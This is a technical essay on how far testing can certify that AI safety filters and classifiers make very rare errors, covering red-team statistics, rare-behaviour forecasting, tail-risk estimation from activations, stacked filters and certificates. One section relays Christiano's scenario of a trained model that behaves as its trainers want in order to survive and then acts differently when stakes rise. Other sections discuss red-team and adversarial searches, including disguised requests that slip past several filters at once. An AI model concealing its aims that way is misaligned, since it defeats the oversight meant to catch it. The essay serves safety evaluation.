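Littlewood also distinguishes the reliability a system has from the reliability anyone can demonstrate before it enters service. Some aircraft software has an excellent record over many years of use. The engineers who approved it turned out to be right, but they did not have that record when they made the decision.

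### What a clean red-team result shows

Developers often test language models with red-team suites, collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates what can be concluded when a model gives no harmful answers. One widely used suite, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, its rate of harmful answers on such prompts is at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, at 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would get this result 59% of the time.

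Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. If the model's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should therefore lower their probability for the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

The test needs about 1.4/p prompts for a clean result to halve the odds of the higher rate, p. Kaur assumes a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, so a clean result can halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence. Ten times as many prompts would lower this threshold tenfold, and requiring a larger drop in the odds would raise it.

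The rarer the harm, the less a clean result shifts the odds compared with a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts and the same two hypotheses, one harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.3. As the two rates fall, the effect of a clean result approaches zero, while one harmful answer comes close to doubling the odds. The two results shift the odds equally when the higher rate is 0.133%, and above that a clean result shifts them more.

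Kaur presents this as a point in favour of benchmarks, which is fair, but the comparison becomes odd at higher rates. When the higher rate is above about 0.27%, one harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would probably have produced more. At 1%, where Kaur finds a clean result 1.4 times as informative as a single failure, both results therefore favour the lower rate.

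Testers who can reproduce a failure have also shown that the model can give the harmful answer, a possibility that no clean result can rule out. If the error must never happen, the operator may not need to know anything else.

Testers learn more from a trial when its result depends more strongly on whether the model is unsafe or acceptable. Suppose a skilled red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Under the hypotheses above, testers would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to lower the odds as much. If the team still succeeded against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, its failure would lower the odds only by a factor of 1.5.

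These percentages are illustrative. To measure the real rates, the testers would have to try their methods on models already known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable. Kaur notes that developers rarely report such rates. As with the attacks on Anthropic's filter, the attempts within a campaign are not independent, so a campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

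### Why stakes matter separately from rates

Under Kaur's method, if deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. If L is 100 and the odds are even before testing, a clean result has to reduce them a hundredfold. That takes 9,204 prompts if the higher rate is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

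Raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles these numbers, because the effects of separate trials multiply. But this doubling understates how much testing high stakes require, because it assumes the two harm rates stay the same. If each error does a hundred times as much damage, an operator who will accept the same expected damage as before can tolerate only a hundredth of the error rate, and showing that the classifier meets that lower rate takes a hundred times as many test items.

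An operator who wants to limit the average damage has a worse problem, because the test may contain no example of the most damaging event. Suppose a miss usually does $100 of harm, but one miss in a million does $1 billion. The average is then about $1,100 per miss. An investigator who followed up 10,000 misses would have a 99% chance of finding no billion-dollar misses and therefore reporting an average of $100.

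The investigator can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3 in 10,000 misses are of the costly kind. If no miss can cost more than $1 billion, the average loss could still be as high as $300,000 per miss. Without such a maximum, a sample of any size sets no limit on the average loss, because an event too rare to appear in the sample could be costly enough to dominate the average.

A miss rate also does not show which requests the filter misses. Suppose that one harmful request in 1,000 is a thousand times as damaging as each of the others. One filter misses 1% of both kinds, while another misses 0.9% of the ordinary ones and all of the very damaging ones. Both have a miss rate of about 1%, but the second lets through about 50 times as much damage. A test with 299 harmful requests has only about a one in four chance of including at least one of the very damaging kind.

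### Errors at the worst moment

Errors on the second filter coincide with high stakes. In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that designers of AI systems should plan for this. Training data never cover everything, so a learning system will keep making mistakes after its release. Theorists can often prove that a system makes only a limited number of mistakes in total, but such proofs don't show when the mistakes will occur. Unless designers can justify an assumption about timing, they should check what happens if the mistakes come when they do the most harm.

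Christiano gives two reasons why this might happen. First, training keeps models that score well, including models with their own aims that behave as their trainers want in order to survive. Such a model might act differently once the stakes are high. Second, a system might take seriously the possibility that its world is a simulation about to end. It could behave normally for a long time and then very strangely. Christiano calls both scenarios somewhat outlandish and does not know whether the concern is limited to cases like them.

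It is unsafe to assume that a filter's errors are unrelated to the stakes. The people with the most damaging requests have the most reason to search for its errors. Very damaging requests are also rare, so the training data contain few examples of them, and Feldman's argument about small groups suggests that a classifier is likely to err on them. Neither reason shows that errors will occur at the worst possible moment.

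Christiano's preferred solution is to build systems that can survive a few errors at any time. This is possible in a low-stakes setting, where no single decision matters much and the operator can correct the classifier before the damage adds up, but not in a high-stakes one, where the correction comes too late.

Continued learning is a strong protection when the stakes are low. Suppose a spam filter makes 200 kinds of error. Its operator checks a random 1% of its decisions and retrains it whenever a check finds an error, which removes that kind of error for good. On average, each kind causes 100 errors before a check finds one, so all 200 kinds together cause about 20,000. If traffic changes and a new kind of error appears, it adds about 100 more. The operator can tolerate this. This protection doesn't require a test set, but it does require checkers who recognise errors and retraining that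 works.

A classifier frozen at release may make the same mistake over and over, as the post on Arbital points out. Retraining might correct the mistake, but it produces a new classifier that nobody has tested, and the old one's certificate doesn't apply to it.

When the stakes are high, limiting the total number of errors does not help, because the first of the 100 errors does the damage. The operator could have a person check every decision before it takes effect, but then the person is making the decisions. Otherwise the operator needs evidence before release that the first error is very unlikely, and collecting that evidence takes 60 days of labelled traffic for each day of use.

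### Using evidence from before the test

The calculations for the filter have used the test as the only evidence. Engineers usually know more, such as how a system works and how similar systems performed, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without overstating it. Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. The assessor needs to state only a probability θ that the failure rate is already at or below an engineering goal ε, and the lowest realistic failure rate, rather than a complete prior distribution. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim.

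Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most p. If the test finds no failures, the least favourable prior allows only two rates. The system's rate is ε with probability θ, and just above p with probability 1 − θ. A good system is then no better than the goal requires, and a bad one is as hard to detect as it can be. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim after n successes is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

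Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

The numerator is 0.75 if θ is 90% and 5.1 if θ is 10%, compared with 3.0 in the rule of three. Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality to conclude that it is at least as safe as a human driver, instead of the 275 million that the rule of three requires. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. At 50%, the requirement is almost the same as without any prior evidence. The two approaches use "confidence" in different senses, so the comparison is only rough, but strong prior evidence can clearly replace a good deal of testing.

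The shorter test requires strong prior confidence. To limit the chance of any error in a day to 5%, the filter's error rate has to be at most 1 in 200 million. The test shrinks from 60 days of traffic to about 15 if the developers are already 90% sure that the filter meets a goal a hundred times lower. That goal is at most one error in 20 billion requests, which is more than five years of traffic. No amount of error-free testing will then support a claim stricter than this goal, because the prior evidence gives no reason to believe one. Salako and Muhammad concede in their 2025 paper that the prior statements strongly influence the result when the reliability requirement is extreme.

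### Where the prior comes from

For conventional safety software, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how many similar systems that passed the same checks later proved free of dangerous faults. They are most hopeful about simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops a car, because engineers can verify these by established methods.

Such a record is much harder to find for a filter. Knowing how many earlier filters erred less than once in 20 billion requests would require measuring error rates that low, which is impractical. Good development practice is not enough either. Littlewood found surprisingly little evidence on how reliable the software from any particular development process was, and even good data would describe only the average product. Expert judgement has a mixed record, since engineers were right about the safety of several airliners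 but wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

Littlewood describes one design that makes a strong prior easier to defend. A complex main system has a very simple backup, and engineers try to prove that the backup is perfect. If the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect despite the proof, the whole system fails on at most one demand in a million. This assumes that the main system's failures are unrelated to whether the backup is perfect, which is easier to believe than that two complex programs fail independently. The design suits a reactor because engineers can state exactly when it should shut down. Nobody has an exact definition of a harmful request, so engineers can't prove that a backup filter would catch every one.

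Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality before its makers release a new version. If the makers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, they need about 19 million more miles to make the same claim for it. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million, more than in the original test. Developers who update a filter every few weeks would need more testing after each update.

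### Failures, coarse logs and correlated successes

The method's fourfold reduction in testing holds only while the system makes no errors, and errors can increase the testing required. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the cars have 43 fatal events. An assessor with 90% prior confidence then needs about 79 billion miles, roughly sixteen times the 5 billion in the RAND study.

The detail an operator records about each failure also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a classifier that decides whether a car's safety system should intervene. Some logs show only that the classifier failed, while others show whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. The missing detail can make a very large difference after even one failure, though it makes none if there are no failures.

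If the assessor's prior evidence concerns only the total error rate, every classifier good enough to meet the goal might make false alarms but never miss a danger. In that case, a classifier that misses even one danger cannot meet the goal, so the worst-case confidence in it drops to zero permanently. An assessor whose log recorded only that a failure had occurred, and not which kind, would overlook this possibility. Their calculation would seem cautious but be too optimistic, because it would allow further successes to restore confidence.

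The effect is less drastic if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error. In the paper's example, the classifier fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. Restoring confidence then takes about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor would calculate from the coarse log. An assessor would overlook the same problem with the filter if its log counted errors without separating misses from false alarms.

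*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when an assessor doubts that test outcomes are independent and has too little prior confidence, a growing run of successes eventually reduces the worst-case confidence in the system. A very long run may mean that the system is reliable, or that conditions stayed easy throughout the test. If the assessor cannot rule out the second explanation, more testing under the same conditions makes it relatively more plausible.

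## Estimating rarer errors with added assumptions

For each item in an error-free test, the tester records only that the classifier was right. Developers can often learn more, such as how close the classifier came to an error, how it computes its answers, or whether a second classifier would have caught a mistake. Several methods use this information to estimate error rates far too low to measure by counting errors. Each method adds an assumption, and if that assumption is false, the estimate can be much too low without any sign in the test results.

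### Extrapolating from near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model almost always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces an unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability". Queries with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion look equally harmless in an ordinary test, but the first is much more likely to cause a failure.

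Their method uses a small test to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger deployment.

1. Draw m test queries from the distribution expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score.
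4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which makes the plot in step 3 straight at the high end. They justify this choice by analogy with how language models improve during training, and then check it by experiment.

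If the line is straight, the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 test queries gives a probability of 1 in a million (10^−6) for the riskiest of 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

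| Number of queries | Probability as a power of ten | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

Running each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly reveal no failure. Yet according to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts. Extrapolating along the line magnifies small measurement errors. If the developers had measured a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest of the 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 would have been about 1 in 160.

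Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specified harmful answer, which they could compute directly from the model. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to make forecasts for the riskiest query in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when they used 900 test queries to forecast for deployments of 90,000.

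The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the errors were below a factor of ten, the rest must have averaged a factor of more than 1,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to distrust bell curves here, because the tails it measured in language model outputs were far from normal and made rare outcomes more likely than a bell curve would predict.

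In these experiments, Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most about three orders of magnitude. They suggest the method could extend to deployments with billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

Even without a shift, the forecast can fail if the worst queries are of a different kind from the rest. Suppose that 1 query in 50,000 has an unusual format that always produces the harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including one. If it includes none, the ten highest scores will be the same as if the format did not exist. A deployment with 100,000 queries will still contain about two queries in that format.

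Developers could try the same approach with a filter's score. If the filter flags all 1,000 harmful test requests, the lowest scores among them show how close it came to a miss, and the developers could extrapolate from them to estimate how often a harmful request will score below the threshold. Jones and colleagues did not test this use. It would work best if misses were extreme cases of an ordinary difficulty, such as vague wording. But a well-disguised request may score near zero, and the scores of plainly worded requests contain no information about how common such disguises are.

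### Estimating from a model's internals

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called activations, from its input. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed using activations to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that causes one. The Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once. If each is active on 1 input in 100, and they are independent, the catastrophe has probability 10^−40. No search would find such an input, but each feature is common enough to measure.

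The simplest version of this approach describes the inputs by their averages and by how they vary together. It approximates how each layer changes these quantities, then uses their values at the last layer to estimate the probability of the bad output. This requires a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for artificial data but not for the requests people type into a chatbot.

It can also go badly wrong when two layers compute related functions. The Alignment Research Center describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second layer recomputes that function and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do. An estimator that cannot analyze the function treats the two results as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% probability that the output is 1.

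The Center does not expect accurate estimates for every possible network, because the general problem is computationally intractable. It hopes for estimates good enough to identify a system that would sometimes cause harm deliberately, since such a system should be much more likely to cause a catastrophe than one that could do so only by accident.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches to estimating how often a language model would choose a particular next token when its inputs came from a known distribution. Wu and Hilton tested them on small models with one, two and four layers. They established the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution.

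One approach applies importance sampling to a search for inputs that produce the target token. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a simple distribution to the activations and estimates how often that distribution would produce the token. The best-known version splits each set of activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. A thousand observed inputs yield a million artificial combinations, but the method must assume that the two parts are independent.

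Both approaches beat plain random sampling, and importance sampling beat activation extrapolation. The Alignment Research Center likewise reported in 2024 that its methods had not beaten importance sampling.

Later work has changed this ranking. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and input distributions and found that importance sampling often produced no suitable input for the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. The 2024 comparison had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

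Parulekar and Liu's own method works with activations. It starts with many typical sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats until enough sets produce the token. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. If the method keeps a tenth at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the 2024 activation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the activation method did better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency is useful for a safety claim, but the estimate is still not an upper confidence bound, because nothing guarantees that the method will overestimate the next case.

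The new method also depends on an assumed distribution of activations. By default, it treats their rescaled components as independent, with extreme values more common than in a bell curve. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a mismatch between this assumption and the real activations. They could see these errors because they had the true probabilities from billions of runs. A developer would need the method only when that many runs were impractical, and would then have no way to notice such errors.

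Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have had more success with networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends the layer-by-layer calculation to also track departures from a bell curve. The researchers compared this method with random sampling for rare events, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. For probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, the method had a relative error below 30% using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would usually include no such event.

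Trained networks are harder because training gives the weights a structure that the calculation does not take into account. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* still describes random sampling as "a challenging baseline" for trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, and a safety filter built from a language model may have billions. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that training the most advanced models with such estimates is a long way off.

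Internal signals may be useful sooner as a guide to sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses them to identify which partly written answers are most likely to end in the rare event, and draws more samples from those. Every answer still comes from the original model. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, including with large modern models. However, if the signals don't reflect one route to failure, the method will draw few samples from it, much as importance sampling of test items fails on errors that the filter makes confidently.

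### Proving part of the input space safe

For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes prove that a program is correct on most inputs and test it only on the rest. Suppose the proof covers all but a share w of the inputs in use, and the program fails on a share q of the uncovered inputs. Its overall failure rate is then wq. To show that this rate is at most L, testers have to show that q is at most L/w. By the rule of three, this takes 3w/L error-free tests on the uncovered inputs, compared with 3/L without the proof.

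Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, apply this to a limit of 1 failure in a billion runs. Testing alone takes 3 billion runs. If the proof leaves out 1 input in 1,000, testing takes 3 million runs, and if it leaves out 1 in a million, testing takes 3,000. If the proof leaves out less than 1 in a billion, no testing is needed.

Their tool divides the inputs according to where the program branches. In one example, 99.43% of inputs are below 50, and a single automated proof shows that a safety monitor always gives the right answer on them. The program's behaviour on the other 0.57% is too complicated for the proof software, so the tool tests a sample of those inputs instead. Each of these tests provides as much information as about 176 tests on inputs drawn from the full distribution.

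The tool established the exact failure rate for 59 of 126 small programs from a standard collection, compared with 51 for proof alone and none for sampling alone. Sampling still gave narrower intervals on 62 of the programs, and in another experiment it was more efficient when failures occurred on more than about 1% of inputs.

The calculation assumes that the distribution of inputs in deployment is known exactly. If engineers believe the proof fails to cover 1 input in 1,000 when it fails to cover 1 in 100, the failure rate could be ten times the stated limit. More testing on the uncovered inputs would not reveal this mistake, but engineers can easily check for it by counting the real inputs that fall outside the proof, which requires no labels.

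For the filter, a partial proof would reduce the labelling but not the time needed to collect requests. If a proof covered all but 1 request in 1,000, showing that the chance of any error in a day is at most 5% would take 600,000 labelled requests instead of 600 million. But only 10,000 unproved requests arrive each day, so collecting 600,000 would still take 60 days. Ray and Thakkar avoid this wait because they can generate inputs from a known distribution.

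The proof also has to cover requests that count toward the error rate being certified. Suppose the developers prove that the filter correctly passes a set of common harmless requests that make up 99.9% of its traffic. Every harmful request then falls outside the proof. The overall error rate becomes much easier to bound, but certifying the miss rate takes as many harmful requests as before.

A proof seems unlikely to cover most of a learned classifier's inputs. Engineers can prove some facts about small neural networks, such as that no tiny change to a particular photograph will alter its classification. But a classifier that labels every photograph "dog" would also pass this check. To prove that the classification is correct, engineers also need to know the true label of the photograph and of every slightly changed version the proof covers.

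In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) obtain the labels by assuming that very similar inputs always have the same true label. They divide the input space into cells small enough for this to hold, estimate the error rate in each cell by sampling, and weight each estimate by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. If a proof showed that the classifier is correct throughout a cell, that cell would need no sampling.

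In their main example, each input is a point in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. Many cells contain no labelled example, so the method assigns each of these the label the classifier most often gives there. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method therefore counts all its answers there as correct. The problem is much worse for real inputs. The space of 28 by 28 pixel images would have about 10^236 cells even if each pixel's range were only cut in half, and almost all of them would be empty.

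For a text filter, similarity is also a poor guide to the true label, because one added word can make a harmless request harmful. Developers can realistically prove only narrower claims, for example that ordinary code blocks every message on a fixed list, or that a system accepts only requests built from approved templates. Such rules can remove whole classes of error, but a general chatbot cannot restrict its users to templates.

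### Several classifiers in series

Developers can also place two filters in series. If each misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and the misses are independent, the pair misses 1 in a million. The developers can then test each filter separately with 2,995 harmful requests instead of testing the pair with 3 million.

Even a rare shared cause of failure makes this calculation badly wrong. Suppose each filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests overall, but 1 in 10,000 uses a disguise that defeats both filters, and their other misses are independent. The disguise alone then lets 1 in 10,000 harmful requests past both filters, about a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 expected if all misses were independent. Adding a third filter with the same weakness would hardly reduce this rate.

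| Harmful requests that defeat every filter | Miss rate with two filters | Miss rate with three filters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Separate tests of the filters cannot reveal the problem, because each filter's own miss rate is the same in every row. The developers have to check whether one filter catches the requests that the other misses. If the second filter also misses a tenth of the requests that the first misses, a sample of 30 of the first filter's misses has a 96% chance of including at least one shared miss. Independence is therefore fairly easy to disprove when the shared cause is large. If only 1% of the misses are shared, a sample of the same size has a 74% chance of including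 none of them, even though the pair's miss rate is 11 times what independence predicts.

Confirming independence is much harder. To show that the second filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the harmful requests that get past the first, the developers need about 3,000 such requests. Collecting them takes about 3 million harmful requests, as many as testing the pair directly would take.

Butler and Finelli (1991) give the general argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. The probability that two programs fail together is the product of their separate failure rates plus a correction, which is zero if they fail independently. To justify leaving out the correction, testers must show that it is negligible compared with the failure rate they want to claim for the whole system. That requires measuring joint failures at the same extremely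 low rate, which takes the testing they hoped to avoid.

Butler and Finelli accept the independence assumption more readily for hardware. Engineers can give two components separate power supplies and shield them from each other, so it is reasonable to expect them to wear out independently. Programming errors come from human reasoning, and separating the programmers does not stop them from making the same mistake.

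Most of the 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment were individually very reliable. But 1,255 of the million inputs made at least two versions fail, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently, and two inputs made eight versions fail.

Learned classifiers share failures too. In Guo's comparison of 66 image classifiers, there were about 200 photographs that every classifier got wrong, even though each photograph showed a single object and was correctly labelled. If the classifiers' errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no such photographs, even if each classifier had been wrong half the time. Safety filters may have more in common than these classifiers did, since developers often build them from the same language model or train them on the same examples.

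A second filter is worth having in every case in the table, because even the worst case is about a tenfold improvement over one filter. Developers can make shared failures less likely by giving the filters different information, such as the request for one and the chatbot's answer for the other. A disguise that hides the purpose of a request may not hide harmful content in the answer. This is a good reason to expect fewer joint misses, but developers can't use it to certify a specific error rate.

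### Searching for failures and retraining

In adversarial training, developers pay people to look for rare errors instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample, add what they find to the training data and repeat. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), published by the nonprofit Redwood Research, was an early study of how much this helps. In the study, a language model continued stories, and a classifier was supposed to reject every continuation in which someone was injured.

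Without the classifier, about 2.4% of continuations described an injury. Ziegler and colleagues set a very cautious threshold without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories. On held-out examples from the ordinary distribution, the share of accepted continuations that described an injury fell to about 0.003%. This implies the classifier missed at most about 1 injurious continuation in 800. The classifier reached this level before any adversarial training.

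They then had contractors search for injurious text that the classifier would accept, and retrained it on the examples they found. The failure rate on ordinary held-out examples did not noticeably change. The time contractors needed to find a failure roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

The held-out rate measures how often the classifier fails on ordinary stories. Ziegler and colleagues were already near the lowest rate they could measure, so they might not have detected even a large further improvement. They also could not have learned from this rate that a person could find a failure in 20 minutes.

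The search time measures how hard the classifier is to defeat on purpose. It showed an improvement that the held-out rate could not, but failures remained easy to find. A hundred people working at the slower of the two final speeds would together find one about every 26 seconds. Like the attack counts for Anthropic's filter, the search time cannot be converted into an error rate.

Adversarial training helps with undiscovered errors only if they resemble the ones searchers found. This assumption can fail unnoticed, because searches take longer both when the classifier improves and when searchers run out of ideas. The retrained classifier might resist everything they know how to try and still fail on a kind of text none of them considered. The 2022 study measured resistance to the kinds of search used in training, so it could not show how well the classifier would resist others.

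Automated search has the same weakness. Jones and colleagues point out that it can cover the wrong part of the input space and can also find failures so unlikely that they would never occur in use. Their forecasts can help direct the search. In one experiment, the forecasts correctly predicted 63% of the time whether a cheap model or an expensive one would find the riskier query for the same budget, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. Accuracy was 79% when the two results differed by a factor of more than 100.

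When a search for inputs that cause errors finds none, the Alignment Research Center suggests treating the search process as a distribution of inputs and estimating the small remaining chance that it would find one. A thousand failed attempts alone cannot show whether that chance is one in a million or zero. Telling the two apart would require estimating the chance from the model's internals, which researchers cannot yet do reliably for large trained networks.

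## What certificates state and how monitoring extends them

People who rely on a claim about rare errors need to know what it covers, whether developers support it with a held-out test or with added assumptions. Security engineers have long had this problem. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, accredited laboratories examine products such as firewalls before governments buy them. Patel (2026) explains in *SoK* that each certificate covers one version of a product, in one configuration, against a listed set of requirements. It does not cover the next version or features outside the boundary the vendor drew. Buyers rarely open the documents that describe these limits, so they tend to assume the laboratory examined more than it did.

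### A certificate for the filter

A usable certificate would look like the following example. Suppose the filter's developers draw 1 million requests at random from four weeks of traffic. Reviewers label them all, which takes about 8,300 hours at 30 seconds each. The sample contains 100 harmful requests, and the filter misses 10 of them. The exact binomial upper limit on its miss rate is 16.4% at 95% confidence.

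| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Filter version 4.2, with its text preprocessing and a threshold of 0.8 |
| Type of error | Passing a harmful request |
| Limit | Miss rate of at most 16.4%, at 95% confidence |
| Distribution | Harmful requests to the public chatbot, 1–28 September 2026 |
| Sampling | 1 million requests, at random from 280 million |
| Labelling | Content policy of 1 August 2026; one reviewer per request and a second for each one marked harmful, neither of whom saw the filter's decision |
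| Result | 10 misses among 100 harmful requests, from 100 different users |
| Calculation | Exact binomial bound |
| Selection | One version and one threshold, both final before 1 September; no earlier use of the test items |
| Not covered | Harmful requests that reviewers fail to recognise; people who search for the filter's weaknesses |
| End of validity | 31 December 2026, or earlier if the filter, threshold or policy changes, the chatbot gains a feature or language, or an audit raises an alarm |

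Readers who have the error count can redo the calculation under other assumptions. For example, if they learn that the developers tried two thresholds on these requests, they can raise the limit to 17.6%.

The limit in a certificate applies only to the distribution that the certificate describes. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, call such a description of a system's use an "operational profile" and recommend re-estimating the key quantities in the safety argument after release.

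The dates matter because some faults depend on time. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They conclude that many statistical claims about software deserve no confidence. For a classifier, it is enough to draw the more modest conclusion that only knowledge of how conditions change can justify an expiry date. The end-of-December expiry date in the filter's certificate rests on a judgement about such changes and does not follow from the binomial calculation.

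### What testers and regulators ask for

The US standards agency NIST measures face recognition at very low error rates. A false match occurs when an algorithm accepts photographs of two different people as the same person, and a miss when it rejects two photographs of one person. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) set each algorithm's threshold for one of their main comparisons so that it falsely matched one in a million pairs of different people in the test, then reported how often it missed. The best algorithm missed 0.42% of true matches between visa and border photographs. The results tables give such rates without confidence bounds.

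A million pairs are much easier to collect than a million people, but the pairs are not independent. One photograph each of 1,000 people gives 499,500 pairs. If an algorithm made no false matches on them, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 6 in a million on the false match rate. Now suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a face that the algorithm confuses with 1% of all other faces, and that it makes no other false matches. The true rate is then about 20 in a million, but 37% of samples of 1,000 people contain nobody with such a face and so produce no false matches. The limit is therefore too low in at least 37% of tests, instead of the intended 5% at most.

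Grother and colleagues allow for this by plotting false match rates only down to a level somewhat above 3/N, where N is the number of pairs. Using each person in only one pair would make the pairs independent, but an upper limit of one in a million would then require 6 million people.

NIST now also uses a miss rate as an entry requirement for its identification test, in which algorithms search a gallery of faces. Since 30 November 2026, developers new to the test have first needed an algorithm that misses at most 2.5% of the visa and border pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, about seven in ten algorithms with a published result meet this standard. The requirement applies to the measured miss rate, so an algorithm with a true miss rate of exactly 2.5% has roughly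 an even chance of meeting it.

Differences between the leading algorithms are often too small to mean much. In Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, four developers share first place on police photographs with a miss rate of 0.20%, and twelve follow at 0.21%. Telling those two rates apart at 95% confidence would take about 1.6 million independent comparisons per algorithm, or fewer if both algorithms are tested on the same photographs. One developer was on its 23rd submission, and repeated attempts on the same images raise the problem of choosing among many candidates.

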